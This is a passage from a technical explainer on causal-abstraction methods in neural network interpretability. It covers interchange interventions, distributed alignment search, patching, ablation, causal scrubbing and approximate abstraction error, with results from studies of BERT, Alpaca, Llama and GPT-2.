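The search is optimized to find a rotation that makes the swaps succeed on the training pairs, so success on those pairs is weak evidence for the abstraction. The experimenter should therefore measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out pairs.

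Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a puzzle from psychology. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the first two and the last two both match, or if neither pair matches. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, but A, B, C, C is false. They trained a three-layer network until it made no errors on new objects, and compared three high-level models that all solve the puzzle. The table gives the best IIA in the network's first layer, where guessing would score about 0.50.

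| Intermediate variables | DAS | Best search over groups of neurons | Neurons closest to the DAS rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A search over whole neurons would have led to the conclusion that the network doesn't compute the two matches, but DAS found both. These scores come from the training pairs and from the best of three runs. That matters little here, because a rotation of 32 coordinates has only 496 adjustable numbers and the search used 640,000 pairs.

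The concern is greater in the paper's other experiment, where DAS adjusted almost 300,000 numbers to search 768 coordinates of BERT, using at most 24,000 pairs. The task came from the 2020 study of BERT, and its answer depends on the relation between two words and on whether the sentences contain "not". IIA reached 1.00 in layer 9 for a high-level model with one variable for the relation and one for the presence of "not".

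Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the part of BERT that they had aligned with the word relation, and it isolated the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 0.98. So this part was closer to a record of the two words than to a stored relation such as "taxi is a kind of car". Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so either one could pass the original test. In the puzzle network, the same check failed to find the identity of the first object (IIA 0.51), which supports the view that this network computes whether the objects match and discards their identities.

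### Alpaca compares prices

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They told it to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Their version of DAS learned how many coordinates to use for each variable, which removed the part of the search that took the most computation.

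They compared four ways of solving the task. Two check the price against the limits. A third measures the price's distance from the midpoint of the range, and the fourth passes the whole range to the final step, where the comparison is made.

| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | Approximate baseline with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
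| whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| the midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| the range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The network's mistakes usually lower IIA, because a high-level model that solves the task perfectly doesn't predict them. IIA can still exceed the network's 85% accuracy, because a swap sometimes replaces an incorrect internal value with a correct one.

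The rotation had 16.8 million entries, so Wu and colleagues needed to show that it hadn't just fitted the training examples. They learned a rotation for the range $5.49 to $8.49 and applied it unchanged to the range $2.51 to $5.51, where IIA was 0.95, slightly higher than before. A rotation for both limits still reached 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they changed the answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". As a control, they ran the search on a randomly initialized network of the same kind. The search reached 69% at best, against 66% for always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0% in the transfer tests.

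These transfer tests are the strongest evidence that Alpaca checks the limits. The comparison with the midpoint and the whole range is also useful, but it can rule out only the alternatives it includes.

### Months, weekdays and a circle that Llama doesn't use

More recent experiments test more detailed hypotheses about more capable models, mostly ones with public weights because the experimenter has to overwrite activations. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in their activations. This suggests that the model might move six steps around the circle, but it could instead add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

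They used DAS to locate three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. For instance, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. They trained DAS on 3,584 pairs of questions and tested it on 512 others, using only questions that Llama answers correctly. They did the same for weekdays, hours and plain addition. The table gives IIA on the test pairs at layer 18, for the inputs just before the layer's main block of neurons and for the answer just after it.

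| Task | Starting point | Amount added | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

IIA for the starting month drops by about 80 points after this block, so Llama probably combines the two inputs there. The low scores for the inputs in plain addition are an exception. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two numbers may already be partly mixed by that point.

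High scores for these variables don't settle how Llama gets its answer, since both explanations include a starting month, an amount and an answer. The researchers therefore swapped activations between tasks, copying the answer coordinates from "six months after August" into an addition problem. The most common result was 14, the sum of 6 and 8 (August's number). If Llama had moved around a circle, the coordinates would have identified only February. Llama gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of these swaps, counting cases where it gave the sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their coordinates produced different numbers. Copying in the other direction, from "6 + 8" into a question about months, made Llama answer "February".

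The swaps also helped explain errors. Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", but 63% of swaps from such questions produced the correct sum (30 in this example). So Llama had often added correctly but made a mistake converting the sum to a month.

The weekday results are less convincing because they fit the addition hypothesis only if Monday counts as 5. The researchers chose that numbering after seeing the outputs and say they can't fully explain it. They fixed the month numbering in advance, and the evidence for addition with months is much stronger than a high IIA alone could provide.

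Other work applies DAS to grammar. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study how models keep track of which pronoun to use, with IIA as the score. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) restricts each variable to a single direction and scores a swap by how much it raises the probability of the source's answer relative to the base's. Unlike IIA, this score registers partial effects even when the most probable answer stays the same.

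### Training a network to fit the model

Whereas DAS adjusts the alignment and leaves the network unchanged, interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in a 2022 paper, keeps the alignment fixed and trains the network. The experimenter decides in advance which neurons should stand for which variable, performs swaps, and trains the network's weights until the outputs match those of the high-level model. At each step, the weights before the swapped neurons get two corrections, one from the run on the base and one from the run on the source. If the loss reaches zero on all pairs, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network. The outputs can match while the loss is still positive, as happened in the small network for *p* and *q* when one training step raised IIA from 81.25% to 100%.

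In one experiment, the network was given images of four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three it should report. The test images included digits in positions where they never appeared during training. The high-level model had a variable for the digit in each quarter of the grid. The experimenters aligned each variable with the corresponding quarter of an early layer, and also swapped activations between different quarters.

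| Training method | Accuracy on test images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| interchange, without swaps between quarters | 0.09% | 16.88% |
| standard, with extra images made by moving quarters | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| interchange, with swaps between quarters | 93.93% | 94.85% |

The swaps between quarters account for nearly all of the improvement. They put digits in places where the training images never had them, so they give the network some of the information missing from the training set. Moving parts of the images has a similar effect and works almost as well.

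A test with BERT on the sentences about bakers and bread shows more clearly that a network can answer correctly without having the high-level model's structure. Extra training examples made from recombined phrases gave BERT perfect accuracy but very low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Interchange training brought both close to 100% when the aligned activations were in the sixth layer or later. Two networks with the same design and almost the same answers therefore differed greatly in how well the high-level model described them. Interchange training can produce networks that are easier to understand, but its success doesn't tell us how a network trained in the usual way works.

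### What a perfect score establishes

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% means that, for every pair of inputs in the sample, copying the activations at the aligned site from one run into the other makes the network give the same output as the high-level model does after the matching swap. The score supports conclusions only about the sampled pairs, the aligned site, and the outputs under these swaps.

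IIA can vary greatly with the inputs sampled. With standard training and the same alignment, the network for handwritten digits scored 88.80% on its training images and 20.60% on the test images. Even when the test pairs come from the right distribution, the score is only an estimate. If 512 random swaps all succeed, the true failure rate could still be about 0.6%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops statistical guarantees for such causal claims that remain valid when the experimenter keeps adding tests.

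If someone could test every pair and all of them passed, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that a high-level model with one intermediate variable is a constructive abstraction of the network. But an interchange intervention uses only activations that some input produces, so even a complete set of swaps can leave part of the translation undetermined. In the network that finds a maximum, at least one of Y₁ and Y₂ is always 0, so we can read the distance between the inputs as either the sum of Y₁ and Y₂ or the larger of the two. If we always swap Y₁ and Y₂ together, both readings pass every test. The readings predict different outputs if we keep the inputs at 1 and 5 but set Y₁ to 1 and Y₂ to 2 by hand. The network then outputs 4.5, which is right if the distance is now 3, the sum, but not if it is 2, the larger value.

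*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes IIA as measuring how often the two models produce the same output. An exact abstraction has to match on every high-level variable, not only the output. If the high-level model has a chain of intermediate steps, a swap at the first step can produce the right output even when the later steps don't take the values the high-level model predicts. The experimenter has to test those steps with separate swaps.

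Finally, the result applies only to the aligned site. Successfully swapping S₁ in the adder doesn't show whether *w* is where we think it is, and another part of the network might pass the same test for S₁. Wu and colleagues accept that a perfect score may not identify the only correct abstraction. A more flexible alignment map also makes a high score easier to reach.

A low score doesn't prove that the hypothesis is false, as the network with tilted coordinates showed. Wu and colleagues note that a rotation can miss a variable that the network stores in a highly nonlinear way. A search can also stop at a rotation that isn't the best one, so they ran each search three times and reported the highest score.

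## What do patching, ablation and causal scrubbing preserve?

An interchange intervention tests a small model that predicts the output after every swap. Many experiments on networks start without such a model, often with only a suspicion that a certain component matters. Researchers copy activations between runs, erase them, or add something to them, and see what happens to the output. These similar-looking experiments compare different things, so success means something different in each.

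| Method | What the experimenter changes | What the experimenter compares | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | a component's activations, using values from another input | output before and after | part of the input's effect passes through the component |
| Path patching | the value sent along one connection | output before and after | part of the effect passes along that connection |
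| Ablation | a component's activations, by erasing them | performance before and after | the behavior needs the component, or survives without it |
| Causal scrubbing | many activations at once, within limits set by a hypothesis | performance before and after | the behavior survives without the information that the hypothesis calls irrelevant |
| Steering | activations, by adding a fixed list of numbers | output before and after | the added numbers control the output |
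| Probing | nothing | a second model's guesses and the true values | the information is present |

Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* shows that patching, ablation and causal scrubbing also test small causal models, though these specify less than the model of the adder. Writing out each model shows what the experiment does not settle.

### Patching traces the route of an effect

Activation patching makes the same swap as an interchange intervention, and Geiger and colleagues propose treating the two terms as synonyms. But many patching experiments have no high-level model to predict the new output. The experimenter measures how much the output changes, and so learns only how much of the difference between the inputs passes through the component.

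Causal mediation analysis makes this precise. Suppose we change the input from *b* to *s*, and let Z be the component of interest. With L for the network's output, there are three effects:

- Total effect = L(s) − L(b)
- Indirect effect = L(s) − L(s, Z ← b)
- Direct effect = L(s) − L(b, Z ← s)

The indirect effect is the part of the total effect that disappears when Z keeps its old value. In the adder, let *b* be 1, 3, 5 and *s* be 4, 5, 6, so the output rises from 9 to 15 and the total effect is 6. Let Z be the third hidden neuron. If we run the network on *s* but hold Z at 8, its value on *b*, the output is 6 + 8/2 = 10, so the indirect effect is 15 − 10 = 5. If we run it on *b* but set Z to 18, its value on *s*, the output is 5 + 18/2 = 14, so the direct effect is 15 − 14 = 1. The two effects add up to the total here because the output is a sum, but in nonlinear networks they may not.

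If we hold both the first and third hidden neurons at their old values, the output is 9 and the indirect effect equals the total effect, so these two neurons mediate the change completely. Geiger and colleagues represent complete mediation as a chain of three variables, X → Z → Y, with no arrow directly from the input X to the output Y.

The chain preserves the route of the effect but doesn't specify what Z represents. The other adder, whose hidden neurons compute *x* and *y* + *z*, fits the same chain because its inputs also affect the output only through the hidden layer. We therefore can't use mediation to determine which of the two networks computes *x* + *y*.

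Patching a component affects everything that reads from it, and opposite effects can cancel. In the network that finds a maximum, with inputs 1 and 5, changing *x*₁ from 1 to 4 leaves the output at 5, even though *x*₁ affects the output through two connections. Path patching separates these effects by changing the value along one connection at a time. If only Y₃ receives the new *x*₁, Y₃ rises from 6 to 9 and the output rises by 1.5, to 6.5. If only Y₂ receives it, Y₂ falls from 4 to 1 and the output falls by 1.5, to 3.5.

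In a larger network, the experimenter calculates what the receiving component would output if it got the sender's activation from the other input, then inserts that result into the original run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an automated version, ACDC. It works backward from the output, patches each connection in turn, and deletes those whose effect falls below a threshold. The remaining connections form a circuit, a part of the network that is supposed to account for some behavior. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients, but it can miss nonlinear effects and interactions.

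### Ablation shows that a circuit matters

Ablating a component means removing the information it carries by replacing its activations with zeros, their average over many inputs, or values from another input. A circuit is necessary for a behavior if ablating it damages the behavior, and sufficient if the behavior survives when everything else is ablated. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behavior.

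Geiger and colleagues express such a test as a three-variable model, X → Y ← Z, called a collider because both arrows point into Y. X is the input, Y is the output, and Z indicates whether the ablation is applied. Y is the network's normal output unless the ablation is applied, in which case it is the behavior that the circuit should preserve. If the experimenter ablates a concept instead, Y under ablation is the degraded behavior that should result.

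No variable in this model stands for anything the circuit computes. An ablation can show that a network uses a concept, but not how.

Finding out how requires studying the circuit itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do a task with every other node fixed at its average value. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes whether a symbol is an opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

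Another of their circuits determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this is right, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model use too few brackets. The researchers tested long lists on the complete network, and it made that mistake. This is stronger evidence than the ablation score, because they used the circuit to predict a failure that had played no part in finding the circuit.

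### Causal scrubbing tests what a hypothesis throws away

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test such hypotheses more strictly. Scrubbing replaces activations with values from other inputs. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the replacement can come from any input. If the component is supposed to represent some variable, the replacement has to come from an input on which that variable has the same value. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should not affect the behavior.

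The adder shows how this differs from an interchange intervention. The hypothesis is that it computes S₁ = *x* + *y* and keeps *w* = *z* separately. For the base input 1, 3, 5, S₁ is 4 and *w* is 5.

| | Causal scrubbing | Interchange intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Value for S₁ comes from | an input with the same S₁, such as 2, 2, 9 | any input, such as 4, 5, 6 |
| Value for *w* comes from | an input with the same *w*, such as 7, 1, 5 | the base |
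| Required output | 9, as before | 14, as the small model predicts |
| First adder gives | 9 | 14 |
| Second adder gives | 8 | 12 |

For the second adder, the table aligns S₁ with the neuron for *x*, and *w* with the neuron for *y* + *z*. Both tests reject the hypothesis for that network. But scrubbing never gives S₁ a new value, so it doesn't test what the network would do if S₁ were different. Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the small model only to choose the replacements and never intervenes on it. They therefore represent scrubbing with the same collider as ablation.

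Scrubbing can therefore accept an empty hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that the first and third hidden neurons of the first adder each store the entire input, and that the output is half the sum of each copy, added together. This small model gives the correct output on every ordinary run. Scrubbing takes each neuron's value from an input that matches the base on whatever the neuron is said to store. Here only the base itself matches, so the neurons keep their values and the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention rejects it. If we copy the third neuron's value from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on the base 1, 2, 3, the small model predicts 3 + 7.5 = 10.5, but the network gives 12.

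Scrubbing can also be the stricter test. For example, a network might have five identical detectors, each of which is on if a number lies between 5 and 10, and answer "yes" if at least three are on. Under a false hypothesis, two detectors check whether the number is at least 5, two check whether it is at most 10, one checks both, and the answer is "yes" if at least four are on. If we swap one detector's value at a time, the network and the hypothesized model always agree, because changing one detector never changes either answer.

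We now scrub the network using inputs 1, 7 and 18, with 7 as the base. The hypothesis treats 7 and 18 as equivalent for the first two detectors, and 7 and 1 as equivalent for the next two. The real detectors are off for 1 and 18, so the network answers "yes" in only 11 of the 16 combinations. Without scrubbing, it always answers "yes".

Scrubbing exposes the error because it changes several detectors at once. Interchange interventions can also expose it. If we take the first two detectors' values from the input 1, three detectors stay on, so the network outputs "yes" but the small model outputs "no". Researchers who swap only one variable at a time can miss such errors.

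Scrubbing also treats each path through the network separately, so one component can send two later components values computed on different inputs. This tests combinations that ordinary swaps can't produce, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Because scrubbing usually compares average performance, errors on different inputs can cancel out.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. They found it much harder to preserve performance with random replacements for the irrelevant nodes than with averages. They defend averages by arguing that an unnatural value is more likely to hurt a circuit's performance than to improve it, so the test should rarely make a circuit look better than it is. This is plausible, but it doesn't address their other difficulty, that two activations with supposedly the same meaning were not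 always interchangeable.

### Features, steering and probes

The methods so far require someone to choose the components to test. A sparse autoencoder produces candidates without anyone specifying which concepts to look for. It is a second network that converts a list of activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the original activations from those features. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and the total strength of the active features.

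Geiger and colleagues explain that if the features reconstructed the activations perfectly, they would be new coordinates for the same activations, like a rotation, and nothing would be lost. In practice there is always some error, and researchers measure how much it matters by running the network on the reconstructed activations. Suppose the network's loss is normally 2, rises to 10 when they ablate the layer, and is 3 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction then recovers 7/8 of the performance lost to ablation. This shows that the features retain most of what later layers use, but showing that any single feature matches a variable in a small model takes a separate intervention on that feature.

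Steering adds a fixed vector, or list of numbers, to the activations to push the output in some direction. It can work even where interchange interventions have no effect. Suppose we give the adder a fourth hidden neuron that is 0 on every input and whose value is added to the output. Copying this neuron's value from another run changes nothing, since it replaces 0 with 0, but adding 3 to it raises every output by 3. The neuron can be used to control the output reliably, even though it plays no part in how the network adds. Geiger and colleagues make the general point that we may learn from steering how to control a network's reasoning without learning how it reasons.

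Probes involve no intervention, so they test only whether information is present. A probe's accuracy reflects all the information the activations contain about a concept if its complexity is unlimited, and how easy that information is to extract if the probe is simple. A linear probe can still be a useful starting point, because its weights pick out directions in the activations, and an experimenter can swap the activations along those directions to test whether the network uses them.

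### A circuit can work alone and still mislead

Even if a circuit reproduces the network's output after an experimenter ablates everything else, the network may not respond as the circuit does when part of the circuit fails. The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2-small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, contribute much of the signal for the right name. Researchers usually measure success by the margin between the network's scores for the right name and the wrong one.

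In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name-mover heads, and the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 because eight backup heads took over. The backup heads' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To confirm this, the researchers removed the name movers again while holding the backup heads at their normal activations, and the margin fell by a further 0.57.

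Standard methods tend to overlook such backups because they measure each component in an intact network, where a completely dormant backup has no more effect than an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues instead measured how much each head's effect grew after the name movers were removed. Ranking heads by this increase placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

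They then compared how the full network and several circuits responded to losing the name movers. The difference between the responses was 0.47 for a circuit without backups. Adding the eight heads that their method ranked highest reduced it to 0.24, but with eight random heads it was 0.50. A simpler ranking reduced it further, to 0.18, though the effect of removing the heads it chose was less similar to the effect of removing the known backups. A small difference therefore doesn't prove that a method has found the right heads.

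Anyone who wants to disable a behavior by deleting its circuit needs to know about the backup components, because a description that omits them may be accurate for ordinary runs but wrong about the effect of the deletion.

A circuit's score also depends on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the network. The original study of the GPT-2-small circuit replaced the other heads' activations with averages and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the margin. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports lower scores when the replacement activations came from another input, and higher scores when connections were ablated instead of whole heads. The version of the ablation closest to the original hypothesis gave a median score well above 100%, so the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full network did.

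For some individual sentences, the score reached tens of thousands of percent. These extremes may be weak evidence about the circuit, since the score is divided by the network's own margin, which can be close to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise traces very poor scores on single examples mainly to normalization rather than missing connections. The differences between types of ablation are harder to dismiss because they also appear in typical scores.

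Miller and colleagues explain the problem with a tiny network compiled from a known program, so its mechanism is known. At each position in a text, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zero removes information the network needs. Both results are correct, and which one is relevant depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task.

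Gao and colleagues ran into the same problem in a task where the model has to remember whether a variable in a program holds a set or a string. Because the two prompts in each pair used the same variable name, patching between them missed the part of the circuit that copies the name. Ablation with averages found it.

Sometimes the choice of replacement values in an ablation makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had picked up the rule "add the numbers, then add one" from examples. Ablating the responsible heads returned the model to ordinary addition, whether the ablation used zeros, averages or values chosen for each case. Such agreement makes a finding more convincing because the result doesn't depend on one way of erasing information.

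Even a circuit that is clearly necessary may not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. With one discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The conclusions held when ablation replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. For the same task, only 23% of the components selected by either method were in both methods' circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits can differ in structure and still be interchangeable in function.

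These circuits consisted of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, and the tasks shared most of the blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to a task, but they varied between examples. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in the circuit for a single example were also in the circuit for the whole task, compared with 89% of the larger components. So the neuron circuits don't give a stable account of how the model does a task, and we learn little about any particular task from the larger components.

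## What can a partial match hide?

Real networks rarely match a small model perfectly. Alpaca agreed with the model that checks both price limits after 86% of swaps, and the circuit that completes "Mary and John" recovered 87% of the margin in its original study. We can't tell from either figure where the remaining mismatch comes from. It might be scattered across inputs, or it might all come from one kind of input that the network handles differently.

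### Three choices behind an error score

An approximate abstraction is a high-level model that matches the network up to a measured error. As with an exact abstraction, we compare the network's translated values with the high-level model's values after each intervention. To combine these comparisons into one number, we choose a distance between the two results, a probability distribution that weights the interventions, and a statistic, such as the mean or the maximum, that summarizes the distances.

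Suppose the low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. The translation rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 + 25, the low-level result is 37, which translates to 30, and the high-level model also gives 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 + 28, the low-level result is 45, which translates to 40, but the high-level model still gives 10 + 20 = 30. The high-level model has no carry from the last digits, so its answer is 10 too low whenever they add up to ten or more.

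This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so if all pairs are equally likely, the error is 10 in 45% of cases and 0 in the rest. The mean error is then 4.5, the median is 0, and the maximum is 10. All three figures correctly summarize the error of the same description. How the error is measured also matters, because an error of 10 is serious for sums below 100 but negligible as a proportion of sums in the millions.

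The choice of distribution can change the verdict completely:

| Last digits of the two numbers | Sums that are wrong | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| all pairs equally likely | 45% | 4.5 | 10 |
| both between 0 and 4 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| both between 5 and 9 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| always the same digit | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| both between 0 and 4 in 99% of cases, both between 5 and 9 in 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 10 |

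The description would be 99% accurate on the last distribution, but it would give the wrong answer every time someone used it to add prices ending in 9.

### Worst cases and averages

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) use the maximum distance. In their basic definition, a high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α if the distance never exceeds α for any starting conditions or allowed intervention. For rounding, α is 10. An α of 0 gives an exact abstraction. They let researchers choose how to measure distance, because two researchers using the same model may care about different variables.

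The maximum error covers every allowed case, but a single very unlikely case can determine it. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is 70°F. No heater works like that. They therefore also define an error that averages over starting conditions and over the ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, weighted by how likely each one is, but still takes the maximum over the high-level interventions. For people who can tolerate small errors but not large ones, they suggest reporting how often the error reaches a certain size.

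Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, also average the error over the ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, then take the worst result across those interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) instead averages over all swaps. It weights every pair of inputs equally and scores each swap as right or wrong, so a severe mismatch lowers the score no more than a trivial one.

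Rischel and Weichwald were mainly concerned with what happens when someone simplifies a model that is already a simplification. Small errors can then produce a large one. For example, we can simplify the sum 55 + 45 by rounding numbers down to tens, and then simplify again by rounding down to hundreds. The first step gives 50 + 40 = 90 instead of 100, an error of 10. The second step adds no error of its own, because 50, 40 and their sum, 90, all round down to 0. But the true sum of 100 is still 100 after rounding, so the combined description, which gives 0, is off by 100.

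Their example is a room with two air conditioners. Removing the influence of one from the model gives an error of 0.22 on a common measure of the difference between probability distributions, and removing the other gives an error of 0.39, but the total error is 1.52. They avoid this by using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which depends on how well someone could guess from an outcome which of two models produced it. They prove that with this distance, the total error never exceeds the sum of the errors from each step. In the example, the steps give errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37. The drawback is that in deterministic models, any two different results are perfectly distinguishable, so the distance is 1 whether the answer is off by 10 or by 10,000.

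### Sorting the inputs

If an average hides where a description fails, we can look for the inputs on which it works. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) connects two inputs whenever swaps between them succeed in both directions, then searches for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. The 2021 study of BERT also looked for groups of this kind, but Li and colleagues then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

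In one experiment, GPT-2-small was fine-tuned to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a simple comparison between symbols in the prompt. The network was right 99.7% of the time. A search for where it stores the final answer found an early location with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. On its own, this score could mean that the location holds a noisy copy of the answer.

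Swaps worked well when "A and B" had the same truth value in both inputs, but not when it differed, as we would expect if the location stores only C. If A, B and C are each true half the time, such a location would pass 13 of every 16 swaps, or 81%, which is close to the observed score. Li and colleagues therefore added "A and B" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which identified A as a further variable. The result supported "(A and B) or C" over the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)".

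The second experiment used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the network finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions. The group that passed consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, while questions about the fourth to ninth statements mostly failed. IIA was 98% on new inputs selected by a classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder, and 90% on those selected by a classifier that used only the statement's position. So the hypothesis describes the network well on some inputs and poorly on others, and the network's activations largely distinguish the two groups.

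The third result is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues tried to isolate the language spoken in a city from other facts about the city in Llama-3.1-8B. IIA was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two cities in the same group should leave the answer unchanged, so a location in the network with no effect on the output would also score high. The 98% scores are therefore almost no evidence that the location Li and colleagues tested represents language, and they conclude that it doesn't represent language in general.

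### What a certificate covers

Experimenters often watch a score as the tests run, and stop when it looks good enough or search for failures when it doesn't. Ordinary confidence intervals require the number of tests to be fixed in advance. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that contain the true average at every stage of testing with a chosen probability, such as 95%, so experimenters can check them as often as they like. They can also test suspected failures more often, as long as they reweight the results to match the original distribution.

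Asiaee applied this to a network that recognizes handwritten digits and to versions that keep only 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test took two images and swapped each kept unit's value between them with a fixed probability. The table gives the share of tests in which the full and reduced networks made the same prediction.

| How the units were reduced | Swap probability 10% | Swap probability 50% |
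|---|---|---|
| merging units | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| keeping the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| keeping random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With a swap probability of 10%, Asiaee needed 93 tests to certify that the network with merged units agreed with the original at least 90% of the time. An older method, which ignores how much the results vary, needed 1,219. With a swap probability of 50%, none of the reduced networks came close to 90% agreement. Agreement at 10% is also easy enough to reach that a random choice of units can be certified at the same level.

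A certificate is only as informative as the distribution of interventions used to test the model. Asiaee says that it shows a score is reliably estimated, not that the small model has the right causal structure. In the "Mary and John" circuit, for example, restoring only the three name-mover heads recovered an estimated 96.4% of the behavior, and 110 tests were enough to certify at least 90%. But the three-head circuit leaves out the backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed.

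### States that no input produces

When half the units come from one image and half from another, the mixture may be unlike anything the network computes from a real image. This could account for some of the drop from 98.4% to 55.9%.

The network that finds a maximum gives a simple example. On the inputs 1 and 5, Y₁ is 0 and Y₂ is 4, and on 5 and 1 the values are swapped. If we copy only Y₁ from the second run into the first, both activations are 4 and the output is (4 + 4 + 6) / 2 = 7, which is larger than either input. Y₁ and Y₂ each often take the value 4, but no input makes both positive at once.

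A small model can fail in such a state and still be right about everything the network does normally. Whether we should count the failure depends on what we want from the model. Editing or steering the network may well put it in such states, so the failure matters more to someone who plans to do that than to someone who only wants to know how the network handles ordinary inputs. But if we exclude these states, we can't find out whether this network's output depends on the sum of Y₁ and Y₂ or on the larger of the two.

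### Testing the tests

Nobody knows the correct high-level description of a trained language model, so it is hard to tell whether a measure scores correct descriptions higher than wrong ones. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses ten simulated systems whose high-level descriptions are well established. They include gas particles (described by the gas laws), predators and prey, transistors (described as logic gates), and a small transformer compiled from a known program. The paper compares more than thirty measures on these correct descriptions and on incorrect ones made for each system.

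Measures based on intervention were the best at distinguishing correct descriptions from incorrect ones. Comparing outputs, correlations or the information in activations was much less reliable. But interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) detected only two of six subtler faults planted in separate small models, partly because it checks only the output.

Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called the causal abstraction error. It averages the mismatch over random interventions, often on several variables at once. It also overwrites the variables that a description omits, because the description treats them as irrelevant. The measure detected all six faults, but it missed two without the check on omitted variables. The same researchers designed the measure and planted the faults, so the perfect result is weaker evidence than it would be in an independent test. IIA's four misses are more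 informative, because they are examples of specific kinds of error that can be present even when the IIA score is high.

The check on omitted variables is stricter than some definitions of abstraction. For example, the distance description of the network that finds a maximum leaves out Y₃, so the check would penalize it, even though the description is a constructive abstraction under Lorenz and Tull's definition. The check can also push a system into states it never normally reaches. In one of the six experiments, this raised the error of the correct description and made the wrong one harder to detect.

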